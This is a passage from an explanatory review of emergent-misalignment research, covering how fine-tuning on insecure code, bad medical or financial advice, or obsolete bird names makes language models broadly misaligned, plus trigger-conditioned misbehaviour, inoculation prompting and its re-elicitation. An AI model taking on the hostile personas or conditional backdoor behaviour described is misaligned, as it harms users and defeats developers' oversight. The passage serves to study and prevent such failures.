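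Three models had a significant gap under one seed but not under the other. The data, pretrained weights and procedure were the same, so how far the models generalized may have depended partly on chance during training. The effect may also have been present under both seeds but too weak to detect reliably.

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during training. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had on average learned 93 percent of the insecure-coding skill by the last copy with no significant misalignment. One DeepSeek-V3.1 run reached that point at step 8 of 40. Two copies from the same run could write insecure code about equally well and still differ in how they answered unrelated questions. This is close to comparing solutions with equal loss, but the score measured coding skill, and the loss may have kept falling after the skill leveled off. Evans describes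 a more gradual process in which insecure code and misaligned answers increase together from early in training. He tracked the probabilities of misaligned answers, which can reveal a shift before graded answers do.

### The controls

The original team compared the insecure-code model with versions of GPT-4o trained on other files.

| Training file | User's request | Assistant's answer | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
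|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Simple code | Flawed code, no warning | About 20 percent |
| Secure | Simple code | Secure code | Almost none |
| Educational | Flawed code for a legitimate purpose | The same flawed code | Almost none |
| Jailbroken | Something harmful | Compliance | Almost none |

Fine-tuning on the secure file did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause it. The jailbroken model learned to comply with harmful requests, but the insecure-code model still refused most of them, so a lost ability to refuse does not explain its misconduct.

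In a further test, the assistant in the training data wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger. The resulting model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so GPT-4o can learn to misbehave conditionally if its training data follow that pattern. In Evans's explanation of the original result, the assistant needs to be malicious only on coding prompts to fit the insecure-code file, but every example in the file is bad, so nothing in training keeps the model well behaved on other prompts.

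In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing examples by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the plain questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25 percent. With only 20 percent insecure code, it was still 22.3 percent. The chat examples had corrected the model's behavior on prompts that looked like chat, but prompts that looked like code still brought out a broadly bad character. The misconduct spreads to every subject but only in a certain format, so this solution is neither simply narrow nor simply broad.

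### Why the request matters

The reasons that users give in the educational file, such as a class on security, change what the same code implies about its author.

The worked example compared a narrow author, who is helpful except about code, with a broad one, who is careless or hostile in everything. It left out a third candidate, the old assistant unchanged, because that assistant would rarely give a novice flawed code without a warning. Suppose it did so 1 percent of the time and a hostile author did so 50 percent of the time. Each example in the insecure file would then favor the hostile author over the old assistant by 50 to 1, and a handful would rule the old assistant out. If the user instead asks for vulnerable code to show a class, the old assistant and the hostile author might both comply 90 percent of the time. The ratio is then 1 to 1, and even 6,000 such examples provide no evidence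 against the old assistant. The old assistant is also the simplest of the three candidates for a model that already plays that role, so the model does not have to choose between the narrow and the broad author, as it does with the insecure file.

Sara Hooker, who leads the research institute Cohere Labs and did not take part in the study, interpreted the original result similarly in Quanta Magazine (2025). She thought the models had grouped the insecure code with other harmful material from pretraining, such as text about Nazis, misogyny and murder. On this reading, the models would not group the code that way if users had requested it for teaching.

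The educational control supports author inference, but it does not compare two loss-equivalent solutions. It changes the prompt x, so the two files train the model toward different conditional distributions p(y|x), and a model that fits one file may fit the other badly. A direct comparison would require two models that fit the same file equally well.

Later work also suggests that the educational file is a less clean control than it seemed. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that models trained on the educational file wrote insecure code about as often as models trained on the insecure file, even on ordinary coding requests. A model that still behaved like the old assistant would have written secure code unless asked for insecure code. These models had learned something closer to the narrow solution, which the inference described above does not predict.

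Dubiński and colleagues then put the evaluation questions inside a message about preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational file gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time in this format and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both formats. The effect hardly appeared in GPT-4o, at 0.3 percent. The original finding for GPT-4o therefore mostly holds, but in GPT-4.1 the educational request confined the broad misalignment to this context without preventing it.

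The control failed altogether in a smaller model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the educational version. The first training step did raise the probability of misaligned answers more when the code came without the educational request, as expected, but the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect the two files shared. Insecure code has little effect on most models of this size, so the failure may be better evidence about scale than about author inference.

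### Inoculation prompting

In late 2025 two groups turned the educational control into a general method called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that requests or explains the unwanted behavior, fine-tune on the same answers, and leave the instruction out when they use the model.

Tan and colleagues first tried this on a toy problem. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers to math questions written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the system prompt during training was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. They then put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example of insecure code. When tested without that sentence, the model almost never gave misaligned answers, though it still wrote insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the rate of misaligned answers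 for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini fell from roughly 20 percent to 3 percent.

A second prompt that worked described the model's code as often containing a subtle error and the model as helpful, honest and harmless outside of code. This is the narrow hypothesis in words. If the model normally learns the broad solution because the narrow one has to specify an exception, the prompt removes that disadvantage by supplying the exception. A similar prompt that did not mention the error had no protective effect.

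The effect of a prompt during training depends on what it means to the model, which earlier training can change. Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that an assistant named Alice speaks German and one named Bob speaks Spanish, then trained it on German answers. Bob kept speaking Spanish when the system prompt in this second stage was "You are Alice", but switched to German when it was "You are a helpful assistant". Without the first stage, training with the Alice prompt did not prevent Bob from answering in German.

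Author inference explains these results, but Tan and colleagues offer an explanation based on optimization. If a prompt makes the recorded answers less surprising, training has less to change. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in the other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a related prediction on four kinds of flawed data, including code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. In most cases, the more strongly a prompt brought out the bad behavior before training, the better it protected against that behavior afterward, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In one base model, no prompt brought out any cheating beforehand, yet inoculation still worked. This is harder to explain by optimization, although a prompt can make an answer less surprising without making it common enough to observe.

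Another of Tan's results fits poorly with author inference. Number sequences written by a model that loves owls can pass on the preference. After training on them, GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favorite animal 25 percent of the time, up from about 10 percent. A training prompt that professed love of owls blocked the transfer, as expected, but so did one that professed hatred of them. A prompt that professed love of birds in general did not. An author who hates owls is a poor explanation for text written by a model that loves them, so mentioning the word "owl" may have been enough to block the transfer.

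Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, prompts containing "malicious" reduced misalignment to near zero, but "You are evil" reduced it much less. In Wichers and colleagues' experiment on flattery, a prompt beginning "Behave as if" worked well, but the same prompt beginning "Respond as if" did not.

More seriously, the misaligned behavior can return under a different prompt. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with the "malicious, evil" prompt and then tested it under harmless system prompts, such as one describing a "maximally truth-seeking AI". The model gave misaligned answers again, though the same prompts did not produce them in the original model or in one trained on secure code. Tan and colleagues had already seen misaligned answers return under the prompt "You write secure code".

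The data are again incomplete, because every inoculated example carries the same instruction and none shows what the model should do under a different one. A model that misbehaves only under that exact instruction fits the data, and so does one that misbehaves under any similar system prompt. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) gives some idea of how models extend the rule. Prompts that bring the behavior back more strongly produce internal activations closer to those from the inoculation prompt, and this closeness predicts a prompt's effect better than similarity of wording does.

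Two variations have had partial success. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously false answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. Repeating the prompt at test time produced 11.6 percent misaligned answers when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, and 21.6 percent when another model had. With the self-written answers, harmless variants of the prompt no longer produced any misaligned answers. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves the inoculation to a training stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. After later fine-tuning on risky advice, misalignment outside the training domain fell from 41 to 17 percent. Ordinary inoculation prompting did about as well outside the domain and better within it.

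### Response length and the robustness of the effect

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how stable these changes are. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and in other runs used the opposite order. The dataset had 6,000 questions, each with a safe and a risky answer. The first round of risky advice made the model misaligned. About 40 safe examples then removed most of the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back.

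The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues shortened the safe answers to match, the second round of risky advice did make the model misaligned again, and the apparently instant recovery largely disappeared. The model had been responding partly to this unintended difference in length.

This mainly affects a claim in a follow-up paper, *Persona Features*, that about 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Rao and colleagues did not repeat that experiment, which used GPT-4o, but any such result now needs a check on response length. They also cast doubt on reports that misalignment sets in at a sharp turn in the weights during training. They saw one such turn, around step 200, but misaligned answers did not rise at that point, and the turn did not recur in later rounds.

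The original paper's central claim, that narrow training can cause broad misconduct, is better supported. Rao and colleagues reproduced it by training on financial advice rather than insecure code. Response length cannot explain the difference in results between the insecure and educational files, because their answers are identical. The comparison with secure code is weaker because those answers do differ, possibly in ways unrelated to security.

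Other evidence suggests that recovery is often real, if incomplete. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) misaligned three models with 12 kinds of training each and then retrained them on 12 kinds of good data. Misalignment was low after most combinations. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful chat, its misalignment fell to 0.1 percent on plain questions and 0.41 percent under the Python-string prompt.

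*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a misalignment rate depends on the grader, the cutoff and the questions, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways. For example, Tan and colleagues counted any answer scoring below 50 on alignment as misaligned, while the original team required a score below 30, so their percentages are not comparable.

Low misalignment rates are especially hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), a critique of the field's standards of evidence, reports misalignment in 5.9 percent of coherent answers after training on harmless aesthetic preferences and 4.5 percent after training on scatological ones. Published rates for deliberately harmful data are sometimes no higher. Tan and colleagues also found emergent misalignment after training on unpopular tastes, such as a taste for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not after training on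 popular ones. Few people would have predicted this result, though one can explain it afterward by saying that the model inferred a perverse author.

### What experts expected

Before publishing, the original team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The Decoder reports that the researchers rated the actual results highly surprising, particularly the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. These ratings are not quite forecasts, but they imply that the researchers did not expect the results.

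Nobody had an estimate of how strongly a pretrained model favors an author who is hostile in everything over one who is careless only about code. That preference is part of the model's inductive bias, and the survey suggests that specialists had misjudged it or had not thought to ask about it. The loss function gave the researchers no reason for surprise, since it is standard and does not cover questions outside the file, and Andreas had already set out the idea of a latent author in 2022.

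Evans ended his talk by asking whether researchers could learn to predict such behavior. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) attempts this by having a language model read fine-tuning data and rate it on four factors. The factors include whether the data teach a coherent bad character, whether the bad behavior looks competent and intentional, and whether it reflects a general attitude or a slip on one topic. These factors come from earlier fine-tuning experiments, so the method applies known patterns to new data and does not measure a model's inductive bias directly.

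## Bad medical advice: training both solutions and comparing them

The insecure-code controls compared models trained on different files, so they could not show which of two solutions training on the same file favors. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) built both solutions for bad medical advice. Both models give bad medical advice, but one otherwise behaves normally and the other is misaligned in general. The broadly misaligned model fit the same medical examples better. This helps explain why ordinary fine-tuning ends with the broad solution, but it also means that the two solutions are not simply tied, as predictors A and B were.

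### The data and the trained components

The team generated its data with GPT-4o, which listed subtopics for each subject, wrote harmless questions about them, and answered each question once correctly and once with subtle errors. Every model the team fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, became emergently misaligned. Results from training on bad advice are easier to interpret than results from training on insecure code, because models trained on code often answer unrelated questions with code.

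For the comparison, the team used a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier research update on the same experiments, describes the medical data, which cover 12 topics. The team trained the models on ten topics and tested them on new questions from those ten and on questions from the other two.

The team froze the model's weights and trained only a small component added at layer 24. The smallest version was a steering vector, a list of 5,120 numbers that the model adds to its activations at that layer. This vector is the same for every prompt, so if it changes only medical answers, the later layers must respond to it differently when the prompt is medical.

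The other two versions were LoRA adapters. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a weight matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + AB

If W₀ has n rows and n columns, then A has n rows and r columns, and B has r rows and n columns. The rank, r, limits how many independent directions the change can have. A full change to a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has about 26 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter has 10,240 and a rank-32 adapter has 327,680. The team trained adapters of both ranks.

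### How the team obtained a narrow model

Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced the broad solution, a model that gave bad answers to about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones.

To train a narrowly misaligned model, the team first mixed in good advice from other domains. The data then covered more domains, so a model that is bad only at medicine should have a lower loss than one that is bad at everything. But the model still became generally misaligned when only one sixth of the examples were bad medical advice. With a smaller share, it learned neither narrow nor general misalignment well. General misalignment disappeared completely only at about one bad example to twelve good ones, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

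In the worked example, an exact Bayesian needed only fourteen safe answers from other domains to favor the narrow author. A whole training run with five good answers for every bad one should therefore have been enough to favor the narrow author too.

The team then added a KL penalty, a training cost for changing the model's output distribution on chosen prompts:

total loss = log loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL divergence from the original model on other domains

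The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the second term, GPT-4o rewrote each medical question, with its correct and incorrect answers, as a closely parallel example in another domain such as finance. The penalty covered both kinds of answer. Models trained with this objective gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

The KL term is lowest when the fine-tuned model answers questions in other domains exactly as the original model did. The narrow solution became the best one only after the team had built this desired behavior into the objective.

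It is less clear why the penalty succeeded where good examples had failed. A good example raises the probability of one recorded answer, whereas the penalty compares the two models' full distributions at every token, including on bad answers to financial questions. The penalty also starts at zero, because training begins from the original model, and it has no effect until the model begins to change, while good advice written by GPT-4o pulls the weights toward GPT-4o's style from the first step.

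A weak penalty can appear to work when it hasn't. With a lower λ, some models showed no general misalignment until the team scaled up the trained component. These models had learned the broad solution, but too weakly for it to show. With a higher λ, scaling up did not produce general misalignment, and the team used only these models in its comparison.

Two other methods produced narrow but weak models. One was training repeatedly on very few examples, about four for a rank-1 adapter and 15 to 25 for a rank-32 adapter. These models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin. The other was putting a single adapter in layer 29, 30 or 31 instead of the central layers, where general misalignment is easiest to produce.

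### Data mixing that did work

Data mixing does not always fail. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) kept all the bad examples and added ordinary helpful chat from a public collection of harmless requests. It also tested a KL penalty, but computed it on the harmful training examples. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice.

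| Training | Misaligned, general questions | Misaligned, medical questions | Incoherent, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 19.8% | 51.7% | 11.2% |
| KL penalty on the medical data, λ = 0.03 | 10.3% | 52.5% | 2.9% |
| KL penalty on the medical data, λ = 0.1 | 1.6% | 35.8% | 0.5% |
| KL penalty on the medical data, λ = 0.3 | 0.0% | 6.6% | 0.3% |
| 5% added chat | 4.4% | 52.0% | 13.3% |
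| 50% added chat | 0.5% | 50.8% | 29.6% |
| 50% added chat, selected | 0.1% | 51.1% | 12.1% |

A penalty on the medical data opposes the same change that training on those data produces, so a strong penalty prevents the model from learning the task. It can also severely impair learning on harmless tasks. When Kaczér and colleagues tried to teach a model arithmetic with the plus and times signs swapped, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 percent accuracy, while fine-tuning with the penalty stayed at zero. The penalty did not impair learning in this way when they trained a model to answer questions in Faroese.

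Adding chat data to the training removed nearly all the general misalignment but left most of the medical misbehavior. In the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, adding 50 percent chat data lowered the rate of general misalignment from 35.4 to 1.3 percent, while the medical rate fell only from 64.3 to 59.9 percent.

To select the chat examples, Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate by how much higher, proportionally, its loss was under deliberately misaligned models than under the original model. This is close to choosing examples by their likelihood ratio, the approach supported by the worked example. They also removed refusals, which had made the trained models less coherent.

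The kind of good data might explain why their mixtures worked and the earlier ones failed, but the amount cannot, since bad advice made up at least half of their mixtures. Open-ended chat resembles the general test questions more closely than advice on finance or cooking does, and a model can easily tell chat from advice. A model that gave harmful advice on every subject but chatted normally would count as narrow in this test, because Kaczér and colleagues asked only general and medical questions. Dubiński and colleagues found this kind of hidden misconduct in models trained on a mixture of insecure code and chat. Nobody appears to have checked for it in models trained on the medical mixtures.

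### Efficiency, stability and effect on pretraining text

With both solutions available, Soligo and colleagues measured three properties that might make training prefer one of them.

A solution is efficient if it reaches a low training loss with a small change to the model. The team measured the size of a change by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They multiplied each trained component by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical data at each resulting norm. Narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss. Even with each solution at its best norm, the broad one had the lower loss.

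Stability is resistance to disturbance. The team replaced a trained component x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y

where y is random noise at right angles to x. If y has the same norm as x, so does x′, and only the direction changes. At ε = 0.1, for example, x′ keeps 99.5 percent of x and adds noise a tenth as large. At every noise level, and for the steering vector and both adapters, the loss of the narrow solution rose more than that of the broad one.

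Third, for a given norm, the broad solution changed the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow one did. The team calls this property significance and takes the broad solution's larger effect as a sign that general misalignment corresponds to a concept the model already uses for prediction. The broad solution also moved the model's answers about twice as far from the original model's as the narrow one did, measured by KL divergence. The team expected this on general questions, where the penalty had kept the narrow solution's answers close to the original model's, but it was also true on medical questions.

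Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that these measures have little theoretical grounding and that they have not tested whether the measures predict how a new model will generalize. They also acknowledge that significance is still poorly defined and that they ran no pretraining experiments to test the proposed link to pretraining.

In the most informative test, the team started from the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and continued training on bad medical advice alone. The steering vector and the LoRA adapters both returned to the broad solution. If the narrow solution had been a minimum of the medical loss, gradient descent should have stayed close to it. Restoring the penalty eventually made a broad model narrow again, which is unsurprising because the penalty pushes strongly in that direction.

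This result is stronger evidence than the difference in loss. A reader of the research update pointed out that the narrow models had minimized a sum of two terms, so we would expect them to do somewhat worse on the medical term than models that had minimized it alone. But this does not explain why the model left the narrow solution for the broad one when it could have improved its medical answers and stayed narrow.

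### Why the broad solution might fit better

A general rule might be simpler than a rule with an exception, but it is less clear why it should predict medical answers better. Turner suggested an explanation in the discussion of the research update. A narrow model must classify each prompt as medical or not before it gives bad advice, and it will sometimes be wrong. Log loss is high for confident mistakes, and a broad model avoids these because it doesn't need to classify the prompt.

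Failing to recognize even a few medical examples can noticeably raise a narrow model's loss. Suppose a broad model gives each recorded bad answer a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.105 nats. A narrow model does the same on 99 percent of the medical examples, but it fails to recognize the other 1 percent as medical and gives their recorded answers a probability of only 0.01. The loss on each of those examples is 4.605 nats, which raises the narrow model's average loss to 0.150 nats. Giving every recorded answer a probability of 0.86 would produce the same average loss.

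Another reader objected that language models recognize medical questions easily and could treat doubtful ones as medical. A third replied that the argument doesn't require outright mistakes, because doubt alone raises the loss by a similar amount. For example, a question about jaw pain might be medical or dental. If the narrow model is 95 percent sure that it should give bad advice, it gives the recorded answer a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.856, for a loss of 0.156 nats. This predicts that a narrow model's confidence in bad advice will fall as questions look less medical. The research update does not test that prediction, and Turner presented his account only as a hypothesis.

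If the account is right, it changes the arithmetic of the two authors. In the worked example, the narrow hypothesis N fitted each example as well as the broad one or slightly better. Here it fits worse, by 0.045 nats per example in the case of the rare mistakes. Over 6,000 examples the difference comes to 270 nats, or odds of more than 10^117 to 1 in favor of the broad model, enough to outweigh any reasonable prior. More medical data would increase these odds.

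### A tie among all predictors and a preference among reachable ones

These two trained models are therefore not loss-equivalent. Their training losses differ, and the return to the broad solution suggests that training can tell them apart. But a narrow predictor with exactly the same loss as the broad one does exist. Let q_B be the broad model's probabilities and q₀ the original model's, and define a third predictor, C:

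q_C(y|x) = q_B(y|x) if x is medical, and q₀(y|x) otherwise

C gives the recorded answer in every medical example the same probability as the broad model does, so their losses are identical. On everything else, C behaves like the original. For any broad predictor, the same construction produces a narrow one with the same loss on the medical examples.

Training searches for a change Δ to the original weights W₀ that makes L(W₀ + Δ) small, but it cannot reach every predictor because the form of the trained component restricts Δ. A steering vector has 5,120 adjustable numbers, and perhaps no setting of them reproduces C, which must identify medical prompts without error. Limited training time restricts the choice further, since gradient descent starts from Δ = 0 and may stop before the model can identify them that accurately. The broad solution may have the lowest loss among the changes training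 can reach, and may even be the only minimizer.

Restricting the class of predictors can thus restore a unique answer when the medical data alone do not determine one. That answer then depends on what the pretrained network can easily express, and in this experiment the harmful answer was easier to express.

Turner and his coauthors report similar results when they trained adapters in every layer, so the small components may not have created the whole preference. The next step is to train all the weights.

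### More capacity and less training

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, directly varied how freely the weights could change by training Qwen2.5-32B models on insecure code with adapters of increasing rank. Misaligned answers to general questions fell from 10.4 percent at rank 1 to 7.4 percent at rank 8, 5.1 percent at rank 32 and 1.3 percent at rank 64. When they trained all the weights, the rate was about 0.3 percent. The rate of insecure code rose unevenly with rank, so the higher-rank models were not simply learning less.

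This fits the idea that a tightly restricted change cannot build a separate mechanism for bad code and instead uses a general one that already exists. With enough freedom, training built the separate mechanism. But full training on insecure code did misalign GPT-4o, so the freedom required must depend on the model.

Bad medical advice gave a different result. Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights of the same Qwen models on it, and the models still gave misaligned answers about 22 percent of the time. Full training can represent any solution a small adapter can, including a narrow one for this dataset, so a lack of capacity cannot be the whole reason training ends with the broad solution.

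To find out how the two files differ, they shifted a fully trained model's activations along a direction linked to misaligned answers and measured how much its training loss changed.

| Training data | Size of the loss slope along the direction | Misaligned answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
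| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

After full training on code, general misalignment barely affects the loss, as one would expect if the model had a separate mechanism for the task. It still affects the loss after training on medical advice. The slopes and the misalignment rates fall in the same order, but this is weak evidence because there are only four files, with one training run for each model and file. How openly harmful the advice was does not explain the order, since independent ratings ranked the extreme sports advice as the most openly harmful.

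Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether keeping the weight change small is enough to favor the broad solution, as the efficiency measure might suggest. They trained all the weights on insecure code with a penalty on their distance from the starting point. As the penalty grew, the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9 percent to zero, but general misalignment never exceeded about 1 percent. In this case, limiting the size of the change kept the model from learning anything. Limiting its rank favored the broad solution, so size is at best part of the explanation. The test covered one file and one random seed.

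Stopping training early or lowering the learning rate can also limit the change. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models trained on insecure code usually learn the task before they become broadly misaligned. They repeated the analysis with medical data, this time measuring a general loss of truthfulness as the side effect. Stopping early avoided it in 67 percent of cases, but the task and the side effect were harder to separate than with code. They could not inspect intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3 percent of the usual value. This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code and kept 97.7 percent of the performance on the task.

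The results of Mukherjee and colleagues are less encouraging for advice. In all five of their models, unsafe advice about home repairs rose with unsafe medical advice along nearly the same line, and changing the learning rate or training length mostly moved models along it. Adjusting these settings therefore reduces unsafe repair advice mainly by reducing unsafe medical advice. The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as safe whenever its decline was not statistically significant, and a model low on the line could meet that standard. Training only the last few layers lowered the slope of the line, which agrees with the weak narrow solutions that Soligo and colleagues found in layers 29 to 31.

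### A search for other minima

If many different solutions fit a file equally well, varying how the model is trained might lead to a less harmful one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such solutions in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with rank-limited adapters and varied the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the training steps changes over time. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. A sudden increase in the learning rate can move a model from one minimum to another.

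They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other. Their measure of success is the largest gap in alignment score among these pairs, on a scale from 0 to 100. A large gap would suggest a solution that fits the file at least as well and generalizes less harmfully.

| Test questions | Number | Largest advantage in alignment score | Correlation of training loss with alignment |
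|---|---|---|---|
| Original emergent-misalignment questions, in three formats | 24 | 16.1 | 0.83 |
| General user questions | 200 | 4.1 | 0.51 |
| Questions from a harmfulness benchmark | 320 | 1.5 | 0.84 |

The 16-point advantage on the original questions is probably noise. The measure takes the largest gap among many pairs of runs, so chance differences inflate it, especially with few questions. When Zhang and colleagues cut the harmfulness benchmark to 24 questions, the largest advantage rose from 1.5 to 14.4 points. On the larger sets, they found no run that was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower loss. Runs that fitted the financial advice better were generally worse aligned.

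The search covered only one model and one file, and the runs had similar loss curves or eventually converged. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have reached the same minimum, or different minima that are all broadly misaligned. They changed only the path that training took, whereas the successful attempts to train a narrow model changed the objective, the data or the part of the network that training could alter.

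The construction of C shows that many predictors can reach the same loss, but the evidence so far is against this being true of the models that ordinary fine-tuning on harmful advice produces, at least where the choice is between narrow and broad solutions. This fine-tuning has not clearly shown the large differences between random seeds that D'Amour and colleagues saw in image classifiers, so developers cannot expect to get a narrow model by rerunning the same training. But a consistent bias is easier to study than a random choice among equally good solutions, and researchers might learn to predict its effects.

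### Prediction from earlier activations

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's state before fine-tuning can be used to predict which questions it will later answer badly. Before the narrow fine-tuning, they ran each test question through the model and recorded the activations, without generating an answer. They reduced these to 150 numbers by taking their squared projections onto random directions. They then used a linear model, with a penalty that discards unhelpful inputs, to predict how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be.

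On held-out questions, the predictions explained between 22 and 52 percent of the variation in harmlessness. Activations from the pretrained network, which had no training as an assistant, worked about as well as those from the finished assistant. So whatever makes some questions more vulnerable than others seems to be partly in place by the end of pretraining.

The linear model is fit to scores that exist only after fine-tuning, and it predicts the same fine-tuned model's scores on other questions. So it can't be used to predict in advance whether fine-tuning on a new file will cause broad misalignment. Its predictions may also succeed partly because some questions leave more room for a harmful answer than others.

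In a second analysis, which bears more directly on coverage, Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between each test question's activations and the main directions of variation among the training prompts' activations. Fine-tuning changed the activations of overlapping questions in much the same way as those of the training prompts. In the middle of the network, at the last token of the prompt, overlap explained 84 percent of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3 percent for random directions. At the final layer, it explained only 26 percent. A prompt outside the coverage of the training data can still have activations close to those of the training prompts, and fine-tuning then affects it more like a training prompt.

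The model's earlier state cannot fully explain how it misbehaves, because the same model misbehaves on different questions after training on different files. The content of the files also matters, sometimes in unexpected ways. Zhang and colleagues built two files from chemistry questions and answers posted online. One paired each question with its most down-voted answer, and the other with its most up-voted answer. Training on the down-voted answers caused more misalignment, but training on the up-voted ones also caused some.

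## Old bird names and harmless biographical facts

The up-voted chemistry answers suggest that harmless training data can change a model's behavior elsewhere. Betley, Cocola and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, tested this more directly with files that contained only names of birds, cities or dishes, or facts about one man's life and tastes. If a model changes broadly after training on such a file, it cannot have learned a harmful act in one domain and extended it to others.

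### 208 bird names

In the first experiment, every prompt was "Name a bird species" and every answer was a name that people used in the 19th century but no longer use. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 such pairs with LoRA for three epochs. When they asked the model how many states the US has, it answered 38. It also cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

Evans, one of the researchers, adds in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the model sometimes wrote in a period style and expressed the period's beliefs about gender. The team discovered the effect by accident.

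The two answers do not fit the same year. The US had 38 states only between 1876 and 1889, when the telegraph had been in use for more than thirty years. Betley and colleagues use "19th-century persona" to mean any set of behaviors and characters that share the assumption that it is the 19th century, and they do not claim that the model plays one consistent Victorian.

At least four kinds of author could account for the file.

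| Possible author | Fit to the 208 answers | Number of US states | Recent invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The existing assistant | Very poor | 50 | A modern one |
| The existing assistant, but with old names for birds | Good | 50 | A modern one |
| A 19th-century writer | Fair, since he would also use names that have survived | 38, or another number from the period | The telegraph, for example |
| A present-day compiler of obsolete names | Good | 50 | A modern one |

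As with the insecure code, a handful of examples is enough to rule out the existing assistant, which would rarely give an obsolete name.

It is harder to choose between a general 19th-century persona and one confined to birds, because both fit the data equally well. The case for a tie is stronger here than for the medical models, where the narrow model may have had a higher loss because it sometimes failed to detect a medical prompt. The bird prompt never varies, so a narrow model could detect it without error, and the preference for the broad solution must come from something other than a better fit to the data.

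Description length in plain English does not show that the broad solution is simpler, because "use old names for birds" is at least as short as "answer as a 19th-century writer". The remaining argument for the broad solution is Betley and colleagues' point that nobody in the pretraining text writes like a Victorian only when asked about birds. They add that a LoRA adapter trained on 208 examples probably cannot move the model far from the representations it already has. They suggest using Soligo and colleagues' measurements of norm and loss to test whether the broad solution is simpler.

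The pretraining argument leaves out the compiler in the last row. Historians of science, museum cataloguers and dealers in old prints all use obsolete bird names in otherwise modern prose, so pretraining contains such people too. A compiler also fits the file better than a 19th-century writer does. That writer would often have said "robin" or "crow", but the file contains only names that later fell out of use. If 30 percent of the names that writer would give are now obsolete, a compiler who gives only obsolete names fits each answer better by 1.20 nats. Over 208 answers this comes to 250 nats, or odds of more than 10^108 to 1. An ideal reasoner would conclude, correctly, that somebody today had compiled a list of outdated names.

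One reply is that a network can learn the list and take everything else from a 19th-century persona. This combined solution fits the names as well as the compiler hypothesis does, so the choice between them again depends on the prior. Another reply is that the network doesn't reason this well. Betley and colleagues expect GPT-4.1 to have little ability to make clever deductions during fine-tuning, and a reader of their post compared the result to stereotyping. Either way, the experiment is poor evidence that fine-tuning approximates careful inference about who wrote the data.

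### Cities and dishes

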